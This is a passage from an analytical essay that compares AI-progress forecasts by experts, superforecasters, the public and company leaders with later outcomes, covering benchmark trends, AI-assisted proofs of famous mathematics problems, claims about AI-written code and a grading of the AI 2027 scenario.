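A second group of forecasters had better credentials but did much worse. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and the organisers pay prizes for accuracy.

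In the summer of 2025, when the best FrontierMath score was 19%, the median expert forecast 75% by the end of 2030 and the median member of the public forecast 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. According to Murphy and colleagues, superforecasters generally agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. The best score reached 94% by September 2026, more than four years before the end of 2030.

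The experts predicted slower progress than a linear extrapolation did. The record had risen from 2% in November 2024 to 19% in July 2025, or about 2.1 points a month. At that pace, it would pass 75% in the autumn of 2027 and reach 100% in September 2028. On the logit scale, the median expert expected about as much progress in the next five and a half years as had occurred in the previous eight months. The table extrapolates from the same two scores to dates with known results.

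| Date | Straight line (own calculation) | Logit line (own calculation) | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 30% | 52% | 40.7% |
| September 2026 | 49% | 94% | 94% |

The exact match in the last row is partly luck. If the 19% is dated to April, when OpenAI released o3, the logit line gives 92% for the end of 2025, more than twice the actual figure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update to the test dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, and some of those errors may have held down earlier scores. Still, the distortion would have to be much larger to make a forecast of 75% for 2030 look accurate.

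Some of the evidence available to forecasters in 2025 came from models' answers to individual problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* found that the best single run had solved 29% of the problems, but that 57% had been solved at least once by some model. Problems that models solve only occasionally are good candidates for the next models to solve reliably, so the second figure gives a forecaster reason to expect higher scores without fitting a trend. It is little help in predicting when scores will rise, and no help in predicting progress on the problems that no model has solved.

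LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, proved too low even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey conducted between 20 November and 20 December 2025, in which the median expert forecast a score on the hardest problems of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

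This test was very small. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, it had only 15 problems, and the four leading models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one. The experts' forecast for 2026 therefore amounted to solving one more problem, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Luck would typically move such a score by about 12 percentage points. The reader also noted that the four earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so only two of the problems GPT-5.2 solved were new.

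The small number of problems makes the size of the experts' error uncertain, but it should also have led them to forecast much higher scores. A model that solves one problem in 15 could easily have a true success rate of 15% already. There was no earlier series of scores to extend, so neither a straight line nor a logit line can be fairly compared with the experts' forecasts.

The best test of LEAP's panel against a trend is its forecast of METR's time horizon at 80% success, because the panel had years of data to use. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast the longest horizon by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The table compares the panel's answers with projections based on METR's three doubling times from January 2026, assuming that horizons at 80% success grow as fast as those at 50%.

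| Forecast for end of 2026 | Hours | Doubling time from 1.5 hours (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 3.0 | 255 days |
| Experts | 3.4 | 216 days |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 | 209 days |
| Trend since 2019 (own calculation) | 3.7 | 196 days |
| Trend since 2023 (own calculation) | 5.8 | 131 days |
| Trend since 2024 (own calculation) | 10.9 | 89 days |

All three groups expected slower growth than even the slowest of METR's trends, which covers the longest period, although METR had published the faster trends three months earlier. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast for December and was only about 20 minutes short of the other two groups' forecasts.

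METR's November update estimated the longest time horizon of any model, at 50% success, to be about a working week. If the horizon at 80% success is still between a fifth and a sixth as long, as it was for GPT-5, it would now be around seven hours. This figure is inferred from two different sets of tasks, but it falls between METR's two faster trends and is about twice the panel's forecasts. In the same survey, the median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, while the superforecasters expected it in 2028 and the public in 2037.

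LEAP's experts were closer to the outcome than the public each time, as domain experts had been in the 2022 tournament. On the time horizon, though, the superforecasters did no worse than the experts. All three groups seem to have discounted recent progress, and they continued to do so after this had led to large errors on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro.

### Todd's review

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, scored the main groups in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and Todd thinks their predictions for the next six months usually took six to 18 months to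 come true.

Todd's ranking of experts above the public agrees with LEAP's results. His ranking of the company leaders is harder to check, because they mostly made broad public statements without probabilities and did not answer the same questions. Todd also had to decide what counted as their predictions coming true. *AI 2027* gave more specific dates, and he counts it among the most accurate forecasts because events had moved at 70–90% of its pace.

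Todd also assessed his own forecasts. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score passed 32% a year early. For LiveCodeBench Pro he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, also well above the average, but he reports an actual score of 53% at the end of 2025. He did better on the 80% time horizon, forecasting about six hours, with a range of five to nine. His forecasts were more accurate after he corrected two mistakes in late 2025.

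The first mistake was to forecast a value halfway between the pre-2024 trend and the faster one that followed, though this can be a reasonable response to uncertainty. For METR's time horizon at 50% success, the two trends implied about 8 and 38 hours by December 2026. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 17 hours, which would be off by a factor of about 2.2 whichever trend continued. A forecaster who chose one trend would be either right or off by a factor of nearly five. If both trends are equally likely to continue, the midpoint has the lowest expected squared error in logarithms.

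Averaging the two trends stops being the best choice once later results favor one of them. By the end of 2025, Epoch AI's data and METR's estimates both supported the faster trend, and forecasters should have moved most of the way to it. Todd did, but most of LEAP's members apparently did not. Their time-horizon forecasts the following spring were below even the slower trend, so they can't have come from averaging the two.

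Todd's second mistake was to misread low scores. He says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%, and much larger than one from 10% to 12%. On the logit scale, the three gains are 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20.

His own FrontierMath forecast contains this mistake. Going from 19% to 32% is a gain of 0.7 logits in about 17 months, compared with 2.4 in the previous eight. Some slowdown was reasonable to expect after o3's jump, and progress did slow in the second half of 2025. But his forecast implied only about an eighth of the earlier monthly pace, which may not have been obvious to someone who saw it as a rise of 13 percentage points.

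The AI Digest respondents avoided this problem better than LEAP did. In the winter of 2024–25, their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, higher than Todd's forecast for the end of 2026, which was already high for the panel. Part of the difference comes from their starting score of 24%, which OpenAI had measured itself, while Epoch AI's best measurement of o3 was 18.7%. They were also forecasting less far ahead, since LEAP's most striking misses were for 2030. But LEAP's forecasts for 2026 also missed, so the longer time span doesn't fully explain the difference. The AI Digest respondents' interest in AI may have made them more familiar with how quickly benchmarks saturate.

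### Revenue

Respondents to the AI Digest survey also forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The median forecast was $16 billion, a little over half the actual figure of $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the actual figure. The same respondents' forecasts of benchmark scores had been about right, and sometimes too optimistic.

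As with Cybench, the survey gave an outdated starting figure. It listed revenue of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the listed figure, and applying that multiple to the correct figure gives $22 billion. Extending the previous year's growth, from roughly $1.7 billion to $6.4 billion, gives $24 billion, which is still too low because revenue then grew 4.8-fold. Cotra's forecast of $17 billion was close to the median, although she had been too optimistic on four of the five benchmarks.

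Forecasts were again too low in 2026. Todd reports that LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, and that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

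## What happens when there is no trend line to extend?

Forecasters of AI revenue and test scores had at least a few earlier values to extrapolate from. Before 2026, AI had solved no famous open problem in mathematics, so forecasters had no trend to extend, and judgment should have had its clearest advantage. The best-known of these problems are the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each since 2000, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

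### What forecasters expected

In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording from the very similar 2023 survey. The AI receives several "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and must "solve one without more input from humans". Respondents estimated when this would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

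The 2023 respondents had said 2050, the latest date for any of 39 tasks. They also gave even odds that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The two answers are hard to reconcile, though they don't strictly contradict each other, since machines could surpass mathematicians and still fail on the hardest problems. The answers also depended on how the survey asked its questions. For the question about every task, people who named a date for a given probability put even odds 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed dates put them 34 years away. Even if a similar effect had doubled the wait for the mathematics problem, halving it would only bring 2054 forward to about 2039.

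In August and September 2025, the LEAP panel answered the easier question of whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics" by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10%, 20% and 60%. The experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter of them gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less. Todd, who was on the panel, put the chance at 7% by December 2027.

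Two forecasting crowds open to the public expected a solution sooner than the AI researchers did. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. An early median forecast from 14 forecasters was December 2033. In mid-2025, traders in Mantic's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, a small play-money market, put the chance of a solution by the end of 2029 at 55%.

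### The solutions of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the second Millennium problem ever solved, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. According to Quanta Magazine, the prize version of the problem is about what can happen when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that the fluid's speed can still become infinite. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

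On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, usually with one prompt each.

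On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the hypothesis as a statement about where a certain function equals zero, which limits how much the number of primes can differ from its expected value. Alpöge published no paper, only 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

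### Did the forecasts come true?

The AI Impacts milestone arrived about 28 years early if OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes without human help. The survey counted a milestone as feasible if a lab could reach it within a year, so this one could arguably have been feasible even earlier, by September 2025, nine months after the survey. However, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The October manuscripts fit the survey's description better because the model received a list of 4,000 problems and little further help, but many of those must be much easier than a Millennium problem.

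The Riemann proof doesn't meet the survey's condition. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That sounds like substantial assistance, which is enough for LEAP's question if a majority of five specialists agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the proof would probably have been impossible without it.

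LEAP's question resolves as "No" unless the Clay Institute credibly reports a solution, according to Murphy and colleagues. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance among mathematicians, so even a proof published in September 2026 could not qualify before September 2028. Mayland had noticed this rule and gave only 2% for 2027, against 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

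If LEAP's 2027 question resolves as "No", as now seems almost certain, Mayland's Brier score will be 0.0004 and the median expert's will be 0.01. If the mathematics alone counted, the median expert would have the better score, 0.81 to Mayland's 0.96. The 2030 question may also resolve as "No" if the institute is as slow as it was with the Poincaré conjecture, whose proof it took more than seven years to recognise. In late November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted that the new proof still lacked a full mathematical explanation and the institute's recognition.

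Mayland suspects that the prize rules lowered other panelists' forecasts for 2030. Many of those who gave low probabilities cited the rules, but members of the public, who seem less likely to have studied them, gave similar forecasts. The experts' forecasts for FrontierMath were also much too low, although no such rule applies there. The rules are therefore a good explanation for the 2027 forecasts but probably only a partial one for those for 2030.

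### A base rate in place of a trend

Forecasters without a trend can still use a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. By 2025, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in the 25 years since the prizes were announced. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next t years is 1 − e^(−t/25). Mayland thought this rate was too high because the problems were much older than the prizes, about 100 years on average. Seven problems open for 100 years each give a rate of one solution per 700 problem-years. At that rate, the six problems left in 2025 would produce one solution about every 117 years.

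| Chance of a solution by the end of | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |
| One solution every 25 years (own calculation) | 9% | 19% | 46% |
| One solution every 117 years (own calculation) | 2% | 4% | 12% |

The experts were free to depart from history, but their medians for 2027 and 2030 are almost the same as the higher base rate, which counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI. So up to 2030, the typical expert expected roughly what someone might have forecast for human mathematicians alone. Only the 2040 forecast clearly added something for AI.

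Mayland's forecast for 2030 was twice as high mainly because of a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Hassabis was right about the problem and only about two months too early, although a rival company announced the solution. Outside information like this can justify departing from a base rate, but forecasters had to decide whether to believe someone with a product to promote. One LEAP expert instead cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

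Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made a broader prediction the next month. On the podcast Moonshots (2025), he described a "San Francisco consensus" that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within one to two years. According to Todd, the AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". The events of autumn 2026 fit Schmidt's dates well. But he gave no probability and no test of what counts as a world-class mathematician, and Todd picked out his forecast after the event, so its success is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecast had been registered in advance.

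### Did FrontierMath give warning?

Another option is to extend the trend in a related measure, or proxy. The best score on FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers, rose from about 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, the month OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes. To predict that result from FrontierMath, a forecaster would have had to project the scores and decide what score would indicate that AI could solve a famous open problem.

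Todd says he went wrong on both steps. He did not expect FrontierMath to saturate so quickly, and he thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. He had forecast a score of 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, so even if he had expected a solution to a Millennium Prize problem as soon as the benchmark was nearly solved, he would have been years late. The median LEAP expert expected only 75% by 2030. Forecasters therefore missed the breakthrough in open problems partly because they failed to extend a trend that did exist.

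The doubts about the second step were reasonable. Benchmark writers choose problems that somebody has already solved, whereas a famous problem stays open because the known methods have failed on it. One mathematician on the panel pointed out that Olympiad problems take gifted students an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Others said AI still solved fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, or that it could apply known techniques but not invent the concepts a breakthrough would need.

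One expert objected on more technical grounds that reinforcement learning needs problems on which a computer can reward success, and that it was unclear how to provide them beyond the level of human experts. Proof checkers offer a way around this because they can confirm a proof that nobody has written before. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an AI agent that checked its steps in Lean and solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some of LEAP's more optimistic forecasters had argued in 2025 that mathematics would suit AI because proofs can be checked, and that combining language models with tools such as Lean might be enough.

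The October results suggest that AI was much worse at open problems than at known ones, but that this did not mean a long wait for results. OpenAI's model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems it received, far below the 94% on FrontierMath, but 9% of 4,000 problems is still hundreds of results. The forecasting questions also required only one success from a list. If AI had an independent 10% chance of solving each of the six remaining Millennium problems, its chance of solving at least one would be 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%. A forecaster who asked only whether AI could solve a typical famous problem would have been too pessimistic.

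### Warnings from other open problems

Results on less famous open problems were a closer proxy than FrontierMath, but they covered only a short period. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how mathematicians tested an AI system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23 and matched them on 36. One of the mathematicians said that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months, so the tests gave little reason to expect a solution to a Millennium problem within a year.

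Results in 2026 were much stronger. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's model disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture in May and that Claude solved the long-standing Jacobian conjecture in July. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis that still produced a major result. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie where Riemann predicted, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%.

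Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That may have been true mathematically, because a proof covering two thirds of the zeros need not lead to one covering all of them. But the result was also evidence about what AI could do, and Alpöge and Claude had a full proof three months later.

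Such results don't seem to have made the small Metaculus crowd more optimistic. By mid-2026 its median had slipped to December 2035, and Metaculus showed a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030, down from 39.3% in the earlier snapshot. With only 17 forecasters, a few new entries could explain the change. Specialists also still saw important limits. *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), an interview published a week before the Navier–Stokes announcement, discusses models that combine known techniques well but struggle with intuition and building theories. Litt, a mathematician, may still have been right about those weaknesses, since a model might solve a famous problem without overcoming them.

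### Is a proxy extrapolation or judgment?

A proxy forecast is still extrapolation if past data connect the proxy to the outcome. Wright's law, for example, predicts costs from production, and forecasters can fit that relationship to earlier years. In 2025, nobody could fit a relationship between FrontierMath scores and progress on the Millennium problems. A fitted curve could have predicted the benchmark score, but a person had to guess what that score meant for open problems. Mayland said he did not know whether mathematics benchmarks were a useful guide. So his forecast, and any other that relied on FrontierMath, was a judgment even if it began with a trend.

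That is starting to change. OpenAI's October results give a success rate on a large set of open problems, and Epoch AI has created a benchmark of unsolved research questions, FrontierMath: Open Problems. If developers test later models on the same problems, forecasters could fit a curve to the results. They will have to account for the easiest problems being solved first, which would lower the success rate on the rest even if the models kept improving.

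## How often has judgment announced a break that did not come?

Schmidt's forecast of world-class AI mathematicians came true on time, but a fair count must also include the announced breaks that never came, both stalls and leaps in AI progress.

AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 predictions by September 2026, counting one as a hit and four as misses. The hit was Yudkowsky's bet on Olympiad gold, although he had committed only to a probability of at least 16%. All four misses were predicted leaps. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably less accurate than most, so its success rate of one in five is a poor estimate of how often predicted leaps arrive. It had settled no predictions of a slowdown.

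### Predicted slowdowns

The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in his Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022) that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning", but he gave no deadline. The essay cited research in which larger models stopped improving on measures such as truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. It also described a contest at the computer game NetHack, in which a program that manipulated symbols by explicit rules beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

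Anyone who used Marcus's essay to forecast benchmark scores would have bet against the trend just months before scores rose sharply. Minerva's jump on MATH came that June, and a reader of Marcus's blog pointed out that GPT-4, a significant advance, followed a year after the essay. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus replied that progress on some things is not progress in all directions. He told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. That claim may still turn out to be right, but nobody can score it because it came with no date or test.

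The second warning came in late 2024, when news reports said that larger models were bringing smaller gains than before. Overall progress was speeding up at the time, so the reports were a false alarm as a forecast of a general slowdown. They may have been right about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that no leading company had yet carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, though they stressed that they were very unsure. Outsiders also suspect that OpenAI built GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 on the same pretrained model. If so, the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from a few minutes to more than two hours mostly through improvements other than pretraining.

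One source of progress can slow while total progress speeds up. Suppose pretraining used to add 8 points a year to a measure of ability and now adds 5, while reinforcement learning used to add nothing and now adds 10. The total rises from 8 points a year to 15. This split is invented, but the totals match the ECI's pace before and after the spring of 2024. A reporter with good sources on pretraining could have been right that it had slowed and still have misled readers about overall progress.

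The slowdown in pretraining may also have been temporary. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) mentioned a rumoured "pretraining overhang" that might produce above-trend progress that year.

Some sceptics have attached dates to their forecasts. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a forum post, forecasts that by the end of 2027 AI will still not produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident, and will not substantially speed up software projects. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are strong evidence against the first forecast, if mathematics counts as science. One of the people behind *AI 2027* had agreed with that forecast, so even someone who took very fast progress seriously did not expect such breakthroughs so soon. The second forecast also looks doubtful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2026 the median estimate among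 130 research staff was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

### Predicted leaps

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now". He said it was "just completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better". According to AI Forecast Ledger, the number of American radiologists instead grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, an increase of 17.3%.

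That is strong evidence against Hinton's advice but weaker evidence against his forecast that software would be better at the work, because a hospital can keep hiring radiologists even if software reads some images more accurately. The forecast still failed, since its deadline was 2021 and Marcus reported in 2022 that most people in the field had found radiology harder for machines than it looked.

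Elon Musk forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. There is no agreed test for this, but AI Forecast Ledger grades the forecast as missed. That verdict is hard to dispute, because almost a year after the deadline the best models still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

Other verdicts depend more on the grader. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, which the site also counts as a miss. *AI 2027* similarly said that AIs in 2025 would function more like employees, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that passage fairly accurate. They pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

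Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the forecast easiest to follow over time. On 10 March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said AI would be writing 90% of code "in three to six months" and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He did not say whose code he meant. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean all code produced anywhere.

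Soon after the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, about the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated from industry surveys that AI was writing about 40% of all code. Amodei said that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed the claim to many of its teams. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote closer to 50% of the company's merged code, which is code that engineers have accepted into a shared codebase. He expected the forecast to take nine to 15 months to come true instead of three to six.

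The forecast came true at Anthropic, but late. Claude's share of the company's code had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic reported more than 80% for May 2026 and, in its filing for a stock-market listing, more than 90% for September, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. If the two figures measure roughly the same thing, the forecast took 14 to 18 months to come true, so even Greenblatt's range was probably a little early.

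Across the industry, AI's share of new code has not reached 90%. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that a survey by the software company JetBrains put the share at 47%. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents started more than 40% of proposed code changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, in September 2026, up from 17% in March. The industry-wide version of the forecast may therefore also come true late.

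Amodei was right that the share would rise very fast, but at his own deadline his forecast was only slightly more accurate than a no-change forecast. The true figure at Anthropic was near 50%, so his 90% was about 40 points too high, while a no-change forecast of 3% would have been about 47 points too low. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a ten-year forecast but far too wide for one covering three to six months.

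The share of code written by AI is also a weak sign of a leap in research. Greenblatt guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write large amounts of code that nobody much needs. Anthropic's bigger forecast, that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027, can soon be checked. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance.

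### *AI 2027* and its grading

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is the most detailed public forecast of a break. In its scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that fully automate programming, then automate AI research, and reach superintelligence, all during 2027.

Todd describes the scenario as its writers' modal forecast, the single course of events they thought most likely, which came earlier than their medians. One of them placed it at roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, two years later than the output of the project's model. So if progress is somewhat slower than in the scenario, its writers weren't necessarily wrong.

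To grade the scenario, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a pace-of-progress multiplier for each measure. If progress that takes nine months in the scenario actually takes 12, the multiplier is 9/12, or 0.75. They then averaged the multipliers and divided the scenario's time to takeoff by the average. In April 2025, takeoff in the scenario was 21 to 33 months away. The average in February 2026 was 0.65, which lengthens this to 32 to 51 months from April 2025 and puts takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. They moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future.

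The average covers very different results:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

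The scenario expected models to gain 13 points on SWE-bench Verified from a starting score of 72%, but they had gained only 2.5. For METR's time horizon at 80% success, the multiplier was 1.04 compared with a central path from the project's 2025 model, but 0.66 compared with the path in the project's published graph, which contained an error. The revenue figures for September 2026 come from Todd.

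The overall figure also depends on how the graders weight the predictions. According to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first, which gave 58–66%. The direct average of the 15 predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. Averaging by category is defensible, since computing power is only an input to progress, but it lowered the result by at least nine points.

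A note added in July 2026 put the pace at about 75% based on newer data, and the August update put it at 70–90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. Part of this rise may come from changes in the grading. For the August figure, the project removed old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which included a large miss on SWE-bench Verified. The rise from 65% to 75% therefore doesn't show that AI progress sped up by the same proportion.

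The lowest multiplier, 17%, was for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI companies' own software research. The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast and at first took the figure to mean that it was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they had since lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, after METR published a study of how AI affected programmers' productivity.

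In an invented example, the scenario has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.5, but it actually rises from 1.05 to 1.25. Measured from the scenario's starting point, uplift gained 0.05 of the expected 0.30, or 17%. Measured from its actual starting point, it gained 0.20, or 67%. The forecast was wrong about the level but much closer on the pace, and a single multiplier can't show both.

The average omits some errors. The scenario had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026 and OpenBrain securing itself against insiders and criminal hackers. The August update says neither seems to have happened, though it calls the section on coding automation in early 2026 very accurate.

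A reader of Second Thoughts made the more basic criticism that *AI 2027* contains two stories, one of fairly normal progress until early 2027 and one of an enormous discontinuity after that. The multiplier so far is based entirely on the first. Using it to delay the rest of the scenario assumes that the discontinuity will still happen, which is the most disputed part of the forecast. Good results on revenue and time horizons make the scenario more credible, because stalled progress would have ruled it out. But many forecasters who reject the second story would have accepted much of the first.

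### A forecast still open

The project's own forecast dates moved later during 2025. Then, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The August update added a simple way to forecast this date. It assumes that u − 1, where u is the coding uplift, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that u was then 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Going from 2 to 20 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings of u − 1, which would take 21 months and put the date in May 2028. The 3.5-month doubling time suggested by Anthropic's staff surveys would put it in November 2027. The formula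 is an extrapolation, but all of its inputs are judgments. To estimate the current uplift, Kokotajlo had to weigh a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2 against an Anthropic survey that averaged 4.

Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given this less than a 4% chance.

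They now all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

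The agreement between these methods supports the forecast less than it seems to, because several start from the same estimate of Anthropic's recent progress. That estimate has a wide range, and Lifland and colleagues could not determine why their earlier model had been so far off. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If companies or governments do, the forecast will count as neither correct nor a false alarm. Otherwise, it should be clear by the end of 2027 whether the second story in *AI 2027* has begun.

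### Which outcomes go unrecorded?

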